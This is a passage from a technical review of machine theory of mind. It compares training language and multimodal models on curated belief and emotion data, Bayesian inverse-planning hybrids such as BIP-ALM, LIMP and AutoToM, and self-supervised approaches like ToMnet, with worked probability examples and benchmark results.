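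Researchers can also supply the reasoning that leads to an answer. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses a template with three stages, called perception, situation and norm. In its example, a man is drinking while someone talks to him, and a speaker asks him whether he is trying to set a record for not speaking. The perception stage lists only what the picture shows. The situation stage adds the interpretation that one person wants a conversation and the other's drinking gets in the way. The norm stage uses social convention to read the question as a humorous request to say something.

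To make training examples, Park and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the picture, the question and the correct answer, and asked it to write a reasoning trace in this form that ended in that answer. They discarded a trace if its perception stage used words for mental states, if its stages were out of order, or if its situation stage did not refer to things in the perception stage. These filters remove traces that go straight to a conclusion. But because GPT-5.2 was given the answer, the remaining traces may not show how anyone would have found it.

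### Two ways to train on the data

Researchers can use curated theory-of-mind data for supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the answers alone or on a reasoning trace followed by the answer, while reinforcement learning needs only the final answers.

Most of the studies below use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization, which compares a model's attempts at the same question with one another. If attempt *i* earns the reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

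*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* is the mean reward of the group and *σ* its standard deviation.

*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a reward with two parts. An answer gains 1 point if it follows the required format and loses 1 if it does not. It gains 2 more points if it is also correct, and otherwise loses 2. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the question of where Sally will look for her marble.

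| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "Basket", in the right format | 1 + 2 = 3 | +1.61 |
| "Box", in the right format | 1 − 2 = −1 | −0.23 |
| "Box", in the right format | 1 − 2 = −1 | −0.23 |
| "Basket", in the wrong format | −1 − 2 = −3 | −1.15 |

The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 2.18, so the first attempt has an advantage of 3.5 / 2.18, or 1.61. Training makes the tokens of this attempt more probable and those of the other three less probable, in proportion to their advantages. Extra terms keep the model from changing too much at once. The fourth attempt gives the right place, but training penalizes it most because of its format.

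If all four attempts at a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Questions that a model always or never gets right are therefore useless for this kind of training. A generator like ExploreToM can produce difficult questions on demand, but searching for the lowest possible accuracy may yield questions that the model never gets right.

### Gains on written stories

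Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on 79,700 ExploreToM questions with their answers. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi and from 30% to 59% on HiToM, which has more deeply nested beliefs. Both benchmarks consist of stories much like the training data, about people moving objects in and out of containers. The model lost two points on a broad test of knowledge and problem-solving.

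Lu and colleagues needed far fewer examples. They trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on 3,200 questions, partly from ExploreToM and partly from the program that generated HiToM, and compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on answers alone. They trained on questions about beliefs up to the third order and kept fourth-order questions for testing.

| Parameters | HiToM: untrained | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | Fourth order: untrained | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
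|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 30.3% | 70.8% | 81.0% | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 79.2% | 80.5% | 25.2% | 89.3% | 86.2% |
| 3 billion | 39.2% | 81.2% | 87.0% | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| 7 billion | 52.2% | 83.3% | 87.3% | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% |

GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, scored 69.0% on HiToM and 46.2% on the fourth-order questions. Curated data clearly raise scores on such stories.

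It is less clear what the models learned. During reinforcement learning, the smaller ones almost stopped writing out their reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 88% shorter while its accuracy on HiToM nearly doubled. Fine-tuning on answers without written reasoning gave the best HiToM score at every model size. Lu and colleagues suspect that the models picked up regularities in how the stories are built, and conclude that such benchmarks may not require step-by-step reasoning about minds. A model could in principle track beliefs internally without writing anything down, but seven of the eight trained models in the table did better on the fourth-order questions than on HiToM as a whole, which includes much simpler ones. A person tracking nested beliefs would find the fourth-order questions hardest.

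The larger models looked better in this respect. A seven-billion-parameter model built for long inputs kept writing full explanations that followed what each character had seen. When Lu and colleagues gave these explanations to GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. When they removed the concluding sentence, its accuracy was still 77.3%. Reinforcement learning also left the models' scores on school mathematics unchanged, whereas fine-tuning on answers alone reduced them almost to zero.

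Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) used short if–then rules to test whether teaching the reasoning as well would help (*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*). In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk without her knowing. The rule is that if Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk, she will make the latte with it. The researchers averaged accuracy over four written benchmarks and five sizes of Qwen2.5.

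| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 66.7% |
| Fine-tuning on rules and answers | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with free reasoning | 67.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a rule before the answer | 74.2% |

Models trained to imitate good rules did worse than models trained to imitate answers alone, but models that had to write their own rules and were rewarded for correct answers did best. Oh and colleagues point out that the reward doesn't depend on whether a rule is true or whether the model uses it, so part of the benefit may come from keeping the reasoning short.

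### Gains with images and video

Park and colleagues fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on their three-stage traces and tested them with ordinary prompts that did not mention the stages. The abstract reports gains of 5–6%, but the detailed results list gains of 1.7 to 5.6 points. The largest is also overstated, since a rise from 38.5% to 43.1% is 4.6 points, not 5.6. That test had 253 questions about what a speaker means, so the gain amounts to about a dozen more correct answers. The baseline was the same models before any fine-tuning. Given what Oh and colleagues found, training on the benchmark's answers alone might have helped as much as the template did.

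Reports on emotion show much larger gains. In *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that understanding an emotion means working out the beliefs and intentions behind it. They gathered 24 existing datasets, whose tasks range from naming a facial expression to explaining why people laughed, and used language models to write and correct a chain of reasoning for each example. They then trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which takes video and sound as well as text, by fine-tuning it on these chains and then using reinforcement learning. The scores below are out of 100, though the tasks use different measures.

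| Task | Untrained | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment from facial expressions | 64.7 | 69.4 | 77.1 |
| Intentions behind emotional remarks | 11.4 | 23.1 | 32.8 |
| Detecting sarcasm | 53.4 | 59.9 | 70.1 |
| Explaining laughter | 49.2 | 59.8 | 72.5 |
| Analysing a change of sentiment | 17.8 | 40.5 | 54.2 |

The trained model scored highest on 16 of the 24 tasks, ahead of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Luo and colleagues added the four parts of its reward one at a time. Rewarding correct answers raised the averages by six to seven points, and rewarding consistency with the facts and within the reasoning added another two to four. Rewarding theory-of-mind vocabulary added less than one point. Practice with checked answers therefore contributed more to the gains than talk of beliefs and intentions did, although fine-tuning had already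 taught the model to reason in those terms.

Training on social video has similar effects. The model in *THG-Omni* (2026), whose training includes graphs of the people in a video, answered 71.2% of Social-IQ questions correctly, compared with 54.0% for the model it started from. *AffectOmni* (2026) trained a model on 24,000 video and audio samples, using groups of four attempts as in the example above. Some of the samples came from the training portion of Social-IQ 2.0, and part of the test came from the same collection. These results show that a model can learn to answer a type of question well. Researchers disagree about whether it also learns anything broader, and *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) argues that small language models do not.

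Acting on an inference remains much harder. After both kinds of training, Zhang and colleagues' robot model beat GPT-4o by 12.8 percentage points at choosing what to do and by 12.5 at producing the right sequence of actions. But GPT-4o scored only 2.9% on action sequences, so the trained model would still have been right about 15% of the time.

### The cost and uncertainty of labels

A program can produce tens of thousands of ExploreToM questions, but the 590 scenes in *MindPower* took between 250 and 690 hours to record, before labelling. Park and colleagues could not fine-tune on the theory-of-mind benchmark they used for testing because its 325 examples were too few to split into training and test sets.

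Money would not solve the whole problem, because annotators can only judge real people's mental states from the outside. ExploreToM's labels are true by definition, since a character believes whatever the program has recorded. But when a real person in a video says "Nice job", the words may be praise or sarcasm. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* to argue that the same behaviour often has several plausible interpretations, and that relying on human labels limits how far socially capable models can advance.

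Agreement between annotators gives an idea of the uncertainty. *WildToM*, a 2026 benchmark with 889 questions about 290 clips of real social situations, reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. Kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. With four equally common labels, 0.66 would mean that two annotators agreed about three quarters of the time. If a dataset records one label as correct, training rewards the model for being confident where people disagree.

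Some researchers reduce the cost of labelling by having a larger model do it. Ma, Dang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MODF-SIR* for the component that decides how to process a question about a social video, because they considered manual annotation expensive and prone to error. Luo and colleagues reused existing labels. Neither method makes the labels more certain, and a model that learns from another model's labels also learns that model's mistakes.

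A defender of curated data can reply that people face the same uncertainty. Children learn about minds without ever seeing a verified record of what someone felt, and if the goal is a human-like model, the judgement of most onlookers is a sensible target. This argument is stronger for everyday emotions and intentions than for cases where onlookers tend to be wrong, such as skilled deception. It would also support training on the full spread of annotators' answers rather than on a single label.

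### The range of minds that a dataset covers

ExploreToM gets reliable labels by covering only what people know and believe, not what they feel or want, and its characters do not act for reasons of their own. Sclar and colleagues defend this narrow scope by arguing that questions about belief have definite answers in every culture. They also had to code each type of action by hand, which limits how widely the method can be applied.

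Datasets from film and video cover more, but unevenly. The survey *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) lists a film dataset with 65,600 questions about only 30 films. *MultivationBench* (2026) points out that earlier multimodal benchmarks do not test whether a model can identify people's underlying motives, such as a need for safety or status, as a story unfolds. Social-IQ's clips are in English. Park and colleagues warn that their norm stage may assume conventions that are not universal, since the training data mostly reflect Western ones. A model that has learned from American videos when silence is awkward may misread a silence that is polite elsewhere.

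One possible remedy is broader data. *ZenGen* (2026) presents a benchmark with 71 types of social task, from inferring beliefs to weighing conflicting norms, and a training method that selects data based on a model's weaknesses. The models scored higher after this training than before it across five benchmarks of social cognition.

Broad training data does not improve every ability, however. In *OmniSapiens*, Ong, Boughorbel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on more than 100,000 labelled samples of human behaviour across ten tasks. Its score for recognising emotions rose from 58.3% to 76.6%, and its score for recognising intentions rose from 25.4% to 50.5%, but its score for social reasoning stayed at 25.4%. Five other reinforcement learning methods applied to the same data produced social reasoning scores between 12.6% and 30.6%. The scoring method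 is unlikely to explain the contrast between intentions and social reasoning, because a language model judged the answers on both.

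## The view that models need explicit representations of beliefs and goals

People usually act because they want something and believe the action will help them get it. Some researchers hold that understanding another mind requires a model of this causal process, with beliefs and goals as separate parts that together produce actions. Jin and colleagues argue that theory of mind goes beyond understanding a text or a video, because an observer can apply the same causal model to either one or to both at once. Curated data may teach a network to answer correctly, but it does not guarantee anything inside the network works like a belief.

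With a causal model, we can also answer questions that records of behaviour leave open. Suppose a woman walks past one café every day to get to another. A network trained on her walks can predict that she will do so again tomorrow. But telling her that the first café is open may change her route if she thinks it is closed, and won't if she dislikes its coffee. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, argue that a network with no representation of beliefs and desires cannot predict what people would do if these changed.

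### From Bayes' rule to inverse planning

Planning starts with a goal and some beliefs and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts with what someone did and works out which goals and beliefs would have made it a sensible choice. Let *m* be a possible state of mind and *a* an observed action. There are two ways to write the probability of both together:

P(*m*, *a*) = P(*m* | *a*) × P(*a*) = P(*a* | *m*) × P(*m*).

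Dividing by P(*a*) gives Bayes' rule. Since P(*a*) is the same for every state of mind under comparison, an observer can leave it out and rescale the results at the end so that they add up to 1:

P(*m* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *m*) × P(*m*).

P(*m*), the prior, is how probable the state of mind was before the action. P(*a* | *m*), the likelihood, is how probable the action would be for someone in that state of mind. To calculate the likelihood, inverse planning assumes that people tend to choose actions that get them what they want with little effort. For a person walking somewhere, one common formula makes the probability of a step proportional to e^(−*βd*), where *d* is the distance to the goal after the step. The larger *β* is, the more strictly the person keeps to the shortest route.

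Suppose Mark is walking towards a kitchen cabinet that contains a water glass, and there is a cupcake in the microwave. He wants one of the two, with equal probability, and knows where both are. If he wants the glass, he would walk to the cabinet with a probability of 0.6, and if he wants the cupcake, with a probability of 0.1. Then

P(glass | walk) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.86,

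which leaves 0.14 for the cupcake.

Now suppose Mark falsely believes that the cupcake is in the cabinet and the glass is in the microwave. The two likelihoods swap, so the probability that he wants the cupcake is now 0.86, even though the room and his movements are the same. A solver that used the real locations instead of Mark's beliefs would choose the wrong goal.

An observer often knows neither the goal nor the belief and has to infer them together. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Mark has mixed up the two locations. There are then four possible combinations of goal and belief.

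| Goal | Mark's belief | Prior | Likelihood of the walk | Prior × likelihood | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | true | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.210 | 0.60 |
| Glass | false | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.04 |
| Cupcake | true | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.10 |
| Cupcake | false | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.090 | 0.26 |

The glass is still the more likely goal, at 0.64, but the observer is less sure. We can also use the table to infer beliefs. If we learn that Mark wants the cupcake, only the last two rows matter, and the probability that he has a false belief is 0.090 / 0.125, or 0.72. The question about Jennifer and the cabinet in *MMToM-QA* requires the same reasoning.

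Mark then opens the cabinet, sees the glass and closes the door without taking it. Say that he would do this with probability 0.05 if he wanted the glass and 0.9 if he wanted the cupcake. The results of the first step serve as the new priors, and the probability that he wants the cupcake rises from 0.36 to 0.91.

For a whole series of actions, the calculation multiplies such terms together:

P(*g*, *b* | *s*, *a*) ∝ P(*g*) × P(*b*₀) × ∏ₜ P(*a*ₜ | *g*, *b*ₜ) × P(*b*ₜ | *b*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ).

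Here *g* is the goal, *b*ₜ the person's belief at step *t*, *s*ₜ the actual state of the world and *a*ₜ the action. The last term describes how the person's beliefs change with what they see. The actual state affects the person's actions only through this term, so the method can handle false beliefs without a special rule.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) tested whether this calculation adds anything to what a language model can do unaided. In one scenario, a person walks past a Chinese restaurant, goes on until they can see that a Japanese restaurant is closed, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one. The natural conclusion is that they like Japanese food best and Chinese second. When asked directly, GPT-4o gave this explanation a probability of 1.2%. The researchers then had GPT-4o estimate only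 how likely each action would be under each of 20 possible preferences, and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each preference from those estimates. The probability of the natural explanation rose to 48.4%. It was 0.3% when the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still turned back.

### Joining language models to the calculation

In older versions of inverse planning, programmers had to list every possible goal, belief and action, then write a planner to connect them. They could do this for a small grid but could hardly do it for a furnished flat. More recent systems use language models for much of this work.

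Jin and colleagues called their system BIP-ALM, short for Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models. It answers a question from *MMToM-QA* in four steps:

1. A vision system turns each video frame into a list of objects and their spatial relations. GPT-4 does the same for the written description, with statements such as "In(apple, fridge)".
2. A program combines the two lists, divides the video into one step per action, and keeps track of where the person could still believe the object to be.
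3. GPT-4 turns the two answer options into two hypotheses about the person's goal and belief.
4. A small language model reads the scene, a hypothetical goal and a belief. The probability that it gives to the person's actual next action serves as the likelihood.

The system multiplies the likelihoods from all the steps and chooses the hypothesis with the higher product. For the last step, Jin and colleagues used models with six or seven billion parameters, fine-tuned on 1,000 simulated videos with recorded goals and beliefs. The scores below are for the Llama 2 version.

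| Questions in *MMToM-QA* | People | GPT-4V | BIP-ALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.0% | 44.0% | 76.7% |
| True belief about a container | 95.8% | 94.0% | 88.0% |
| False belief about a container | 96.7% | 13.0% | 68.0% |
| Goal of someone who opens a container and takes nothing | 83.3% | 4.0% | 72.0% |

GPT-4V, an early multimodal version of GPT-4, did far worse than guessing in the last two rows, seemingly because it answered according to what was really in the container. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary video model on the training videos to test whether the videos alone could explain the difference, but the model still did no better than chance overall. This comparison somewhat favours BIP-ALM, because the videos came with no example questions and only BIP-ALM had the form of the questions built in.

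BIP-ALM considers one person at a time, but the questions in *MuMA-ToM* involve two people who may help or hinder each other. In one, Jessica tells Kevin that a magazine is in the bedroom cabinet, but he doesn't find it there. She may have misled him on purpose or made a mistake. Each question therefore states or implies two of the following and asks about the third: what a person believes about the world, what they think the other person wants, and whether they want to help. This question assumes that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet, so she was probably trying to hinder Kevin.

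The same researchers built both this benchmark and LIMP, a system for solving it. Gemini 1.5 Pro describes the actions in the video in plain words, and GPT-4o combines them with the text. If the video description says only that someone "grabs some object", GPT-4o can often tell from the text which object it was. Adding the text raised the accuracy of the action descriptions from 54.4% to 86.6%. GPT-4o then proposes a hypothesis for each answer option and estimates how likely every action and remark would be under it. In one case, someone has just put a potato in the fridge. If that person wants to hinder the other person, GPT-4o judges it unlikely that they would say where the potato is.

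LIMP scored 76.6%, compared with 56.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro alone, 50.6% for GPT-4o alone and 93.5% for people. Without inverse planning, LIMP's score fell to 55.3%. *MuMA-ToM* attributes this to language models being better at reasoning forwards than backwards. They are better at writing a lie for someone who wants to mislead than at working out from a conversation that someone is lying. Inverse planning needs only the forward step from the model. An explicit structure helps only if it includes the right mental states. BIP-ALM scored 33.9% on these three-option questions, about chance, because it could not represent helping, hindering or one person's view of another's goal.

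Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, made the choice of mental states automatic. A language model proposes which ones matter for a question, suggests possible values for each, and estimates the probabilities that connect them. The program then rates this small causal model by

*U* = −*H* − *C*,

where *H* is the entropy of the answer, a measure of its uncertainty, and *C* is a small charge for each mental state that the model includes. If the rating is too low, the program adds another mental state or looks further back in time.

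In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them in an anniversary bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. The first causal model included only what she may have seen and what she believes, and it gave a probability of 0.5. The entropy of 0.693 and a penalty of 0.04 gave this model a rating of −0.733, below the required −0.693. The program then added her goal and her action, which indicate that she believes the roses are fresh, since putting them in an anniversary bouquet would otherwise make no sense.

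AutoToM averaged 80.9% over five benchmarks when GPT-4o supplied the estimates, while GPT-4o alone averaged 63.4%. When people chose the causal models, the average was only slightly higher, at 82.7%. AutoToM's gains were largest for long household scenes and nested beliefs. On BigToM, a collection of short everyday stories like Kavya's, AutoToM scored 86.9%, barely more than the 86.3% that Gemini 2.0 Pro scored alone.

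Another way to improve BIP-ALM is to use a larger model to estimate the likelihoods. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, used models with up to 405 billion parameters, but trained only small ones on household scenes. They then applied the effect of this training to the large model:

P(action) ∝ P_large(action) × P_small, trained(action) / P_small, untrained(action).

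Suppose the large model gives two actions a probability of 0.5 each, and training has raised the small model's probability for the first from 0.3 to 0.6. The large model's probability for the first action then rises to 0.78. With this method, the system scored 81.3% on *MMToM-QA*. When the researchers instead estimated the likelihoods with Llama models that lacked this training, increasing the model size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters raised the score only from 65.2% to 69.4%.

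| System | Proposes hypotheses | Estimates likelihoods | Vision supplies | Score | Multimodal model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIP-ALM | GPT-4, from the answer options | small fine-tuned model | objects, positions, actions | 76.7% (*MMToM-QA*) | GPT-4V: 44.0% |
| LIMP | GPT-4o, from the answer options | GPT-4o | actions in plain words | 76.6% (*MuMA-ToM*) | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 56.4% |
| AutoToM | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | as in BIP-ALM and LIMP | 75.5% and 81.4% | GPT-4o: 44.0% and 63.6% |
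| Scalable planner | as in BIP-ALM | large model steered by a small one | as in BIP-ALM | 81.3% (*MMToM-QA*) | GPT-4V: 44.0% |

The two figures for AutoToM are for *MMToM-QA* and *MuMA-ToM*, and GPT-4o received the same written summaries of the videos as AutoToM did.

### Networks with beliefs and desires built in

These systems put an explicit calculation around a language model. Another approach is to train a network whose own layout follows the causal model. Doering and colleagues built such a network, called BDIBottleneck after beliefs, desires and intentions, to predict where simulated pedestrians are going. Their map has 24 places in six categories, such as places to eat. All the places are open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that up to five of them are closed. Each pedestrian chooses a category according to their preferences, picks a place in it that they believe is open, and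 takes a nearly shortest route there.

The network reads ten of a walker's earlier walks, five recent ones and the current walk so far. It predicts the walker's preferences from the earlier walks, then compares these with the recent walks to predict which places the walker thinks are closed. For example, someone who has stopped going to a favourite place may think it is closed. The part of the network that predicts the destination receives only these two sets of predictions and a summary of the current walk. This "bottleneck" lets researchers change a belief or a preference by hand and see how the predicted destination changes.

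A bottleneck could make predictions worse by discarding useful information, so Doering and colleagues compared BDIBottleneck with a network that learned from the same labels but could use everything in the earlier walks. For walkers with unfamiliar patterns of false belief, BDIBottleneck identified the destination from the full route 51.9% of the time, compared with 43.6% for the other network. For walkers who were also new to the networks, it did so 55.9% of the time, compared with 44.9%. BDIBottleneck was more accurate in seven of eight such comparisons at different points along the route. The researchers nonetheless claim only that its accuracy is competitive, and regard the ability to edit it as its main advantage.

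The edits worked much better for desires than for beliefs. Giving the walker a preference for a different category halfway through a walk raised that category's probability by 13 to 35 percentage points, depending on the type of edit. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its probability by only 1.5 points for familiar walkers and 2.4 points for new ones. In the simulation, nobody walks to a place they think is closed, so the probability should have dropped to zero. A version of the network without the belief part predicted destinations about as well as the full network.

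So a network built to represent beliefs may still make little use of them. False beliefs were rare in the training data, and the network got better at detecting them when Doering and colleagues made them more common. Sclar and colleagues likewise found that the share of training stories that require theory of mind matters. In this case, built-in structure did not remove the need for suitable data or labels. BDIBottleneck learned from the simulator's record of what each walker wanted and believed, and no such record exists for real pedestrians.

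Researchers also use the term "mental world model" for systems that represent a person's state of mind and predict how it will change. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* includes BIP-ALM and LIMP in this group. Wang and Tong (2026), in *Beyond Large Language Models*, propose an architecture in which the state of mind carries over from one event to the next. For each event in a text, their system considers up to three ways the person might interpret it. It rates 40 mental factors for each interpretation, combines the ratings with the effects of earlier events, and predicts what the person will do. These effects fade over 3 to 60 days, depending on the event's importance.

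On DynToM, a written benchmark about mental states that change over time, the system answered 96.5% of 1,420 questions correctly. Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best of the four general models in the comparison, answered 84.4%. The system's designers chose many of the numbers it uses, such as a weight of 0.35 for the person's interpretation of an event and 0.10 for what they want to do. Wang and Tong based these weights on psychological theory, but other situations or cultures might require different ones.

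### Adding the physical world

Most inverse planning models represent actions as simple symbols, such as "walk to the fridge". But what people can do also depends on their strength, their size and what is in their way. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with PHASE, a set of 500 animations in which two simple shapes push objects and help or obstruct each other. In one animation, the green shape is too big to get past a barrier, so the red shape brings a ball round to green's side and they carry it to a corner together. To understand why red goes first, a viewer has to notice that green can't fit past the barrier.

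Their model, SIMPLE, starts with a guess about each shape's goal, strength and attitude to the other shape. A planner chooses the movements that would follow from this guess, and a physics engine computes the collisions and paths. The likelihood of the guess is e^(−*βD*), where *D* is the total distance between the simulated and observed positions. SIMPLE then finds a stretch of the animation where the simulation doesn't match the original, revises its guess to fit that stretch better, and runs the simulation again.

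Ying and colleagues asked 200 people to judge the shapes' goals and relationships in 100 of the animations. The correlation between SIMPLE's probabilities and people's judgements was 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. The correlations were below 0.6 for the other models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of inverse planning without physics. SIMPLE was also uncertain in many of the cases where people disagreed, which is stronger evidence of similarity than accuracy alone. It had the most trouble when two shapes wanted to take the same object to different places, identifying 59% of the goals in these animations, compared with 76% for people.

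### Objections

General models have already closed part of the gap. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* that GPT-5.4 alone scored 85.5% on *MuMA-ToM*, more than LIMP or AutoToM had scored with GPT-4o. On *MMToM-QA*, it answered 98.0% of the questions about beliefs correctly, but only 49.7% of those about goals, which is no better than guessing. General training seems to have enabled models to answer the false-belief questions that GPT-4V did poorly on, but not to infer goals from actions.

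Liao and colleagues' system, PIP-ToM, still outperformed GPT-5.4 by a wide margin. It scored 94.6% on *MuMA-ToM* and 95.5% on *MMToM-QA*, slightly above the human average on both. PIP-ToM keeps a separate record of what each character has seen, heard and done, and uses it to correct the likelihoods so that facts the character could not know influence them less. With GPT-4o, replacing these records with the full story lowered accuracy on the goal questions from 90.3% to 76.0%.

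However, PIP-ToM relies on rules written for each type of question. For 290 of the 300 belief questions in *MMToM-QA*, it could compare the answer options directly with the character's record, and it got all 290 right this way, without inverse planning. The same shortcut was right for only 66% of the goal questions it covered. The high scores therefore come partly from a good fit between the rules and the benchmarks, and it is unclear how well PIP-ToM would do on other kinds of scenes.

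The assumption that people act rationally raises a more basic problem. Suppose half of Mark's movements are aimless, and that these take him to the cabinet with a probability of 0.35 whatever he wants. The likelihoods become 0.475 and 0.225, and the probability that he wants the glass falls from 0.86 to 0.68. An observer who assumes that he always acts with a purpose will be too confident. Systems like LIMP partly avoid this because they use a language model to estimate what someone would probably do, and the model has learned from text about people who are forgetful, lazy and inconsistent.

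The problem may not show up in the benchmarks, because planning programs control their simulated characters. Doering and colleagues' results show how much this can help an inverse planner. They also tested a hand-built one that assumed, correctly, that walkers take nearly the shortest route. Given the full route, it identified the destination 94.4% of the time for walkers with unfamiliar false beliefs, far more often than BDIBottleneck. Real pedestrians, however, take detours and change their minds. Jin and colleagues did test BIP-ALM on 40 videos in which three people controlled the character, and report that the method still worked. But those people had been given a goal, so they had little reason to wander.

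BIP-ALM and LIMP also get some help from the answer options. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that researchers have tested them only on multiple-choice questions, where the options provide the hypotheses. In ordinary life, an observer has no list of what Emily might want. AutoToM can suggest its own hypotheses, but Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that some of them are irrelevant to the question.

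All these hybrid systems depend on the quality of the underlying model. Bayes' rule combines probabilities correctly, but it cannot correct bad estimates. With the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, AutoToM scored 37.8% on *MuMA-ToM*, while the same model scored 48.3% on its own. Vision errors carry over too. If the vision model wrongly reports that someone took an item from the fridge, LIMP will look for a goal that explains that action.

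This dependence makes it harder to say which view the hybrid systems support. GPT-4o supplied both the hypotheses and the likelihoods in LIMP, so general training must have taught it a lot about how people act. A supporter of the general-training view could add that a better reasoner would go through the same steps unprompted. But GPT-4o had the same knowledge when it answered alone and got only half the questions right, so how a system uses its knowledge clearly matters.

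Finally, inverse planning takes a lot of computation. A full video in *MMToM-QA* shows 36 actions on average, so comparing two hypotheses means estimating 72 likelihoods. Three possible goals, three beliefs and three observations give 27 combinations at every step. SIMPLE has to run many simulations for each animation, and Ying and colleagues doubt that people do anything like this when they understand a scene at a glance. They suggest that people often use quick rules, and that a network could learn to produce the results of inverse planning in one pass.

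## The view that models can learn from observed behaviour without labels

On this view, a network can learn to do inverse planning in one pass from recordings of what people do, which are more plentiful than labels for beliefs and goals. Beliefs and goals shape behaviour, so a model that has to account for a lot of behaviour will do better if it keeps track of them. The training is self-supervised, meaning that a program computes the training signal from the raw data, without human annotations. If this works, a new objective could replace mental-state labels, which are the most expensive and least certain part of curated data.

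### Predicting what an agent will do

The simplest objective of this kind is to predict an agent's next action. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built ToMnet, a network that predicts the actions of simulated agents moving around an 11 by 11 grid with walls and coloured objects. The agents differ in their preferences and, in some experiments, in how far they can see. ToMnet receives only the grid layout and the agents' movements.

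ToMnet has three parts. A "character net" condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers, and a "mental state net" does the same for the current episode so far. A "prediction net" combines both lists with the current layout and predicts the agent's next step, the object it will take and the squares it will visit. Training adjusts all three parts together to improve these predictions.

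Because ToMnet is trained on many agents but gets only a little data on each, its weights come to encode what the agents have in common, which works like a prior. The list of numbers for one agent works like a posterior. For simple agents that move at random with fixed probabilities, Rabinowitz and colleagues could calculate the ideal predictions by Bayes' rule, and ToMnet came close to them. In another experiment, the penalty for walking was so high for a fifth of the agents that they usually took the nearest object. ToMnet's predictions reflected a trade-off between desire and effort that nobody had programmed. After seeing one agent take a long path to an orange object, it predicted that the agent would head for the orange object again from anywhere on the grid. After seeing an agent take the nearest object, it predicted that the agent would again take something nearby.

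The researchers then built a version of the Sally-Anne test with agents that see only two grid squares in each direction. An agent passes its favourite object, a blue square, but must step on a star before returning for it. The objects sometimes swap places when the agent reaches the star. An agent that sees the swap does not turn back, but one that misses it heads for the old location, much as Sally goes to her basket. ToMnet, which sees the whole grid, predicted both patterns. It did about equally well on a broader set of such episodes even when its training had contained no swaps.

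This is weaker evidence of belief tracking than it may seem, because a model could get the right answers by learning only that an agent's next step isn't affected by changes more than two squares away. When the agents had different fields of view, ToMnet inferred from their past behaviour how far each could see, but the same rule with a different distance for each agent would still give the right answers.

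ToMnet also predicted only behaviour, so it could not report where an agent believed an object to be. To enable it to do so, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the simulated agents to state where they thought each object was, and used these statements as labels. They doubted that this method would scale, because nobody has such access to other people's beliefs. They suggested that a learner might instead use what it knows about its own mind.

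*Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) explores a similar idea with a network that learns by observing itself. Training the network to predict beliefs as well raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour by at most 1.9 points, from 67.6% to 69.5%. Doering and colleagues similarly found that a network could predict pedestrians' destinations about as well without its belief component. If explicit beliefs help so little in simple settings, training on behaviour alone is unlikely to make a network form them there. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends ToMnet to teams of agents, where keeping track of who knows what may matter more.

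### Tests based on studies of infants

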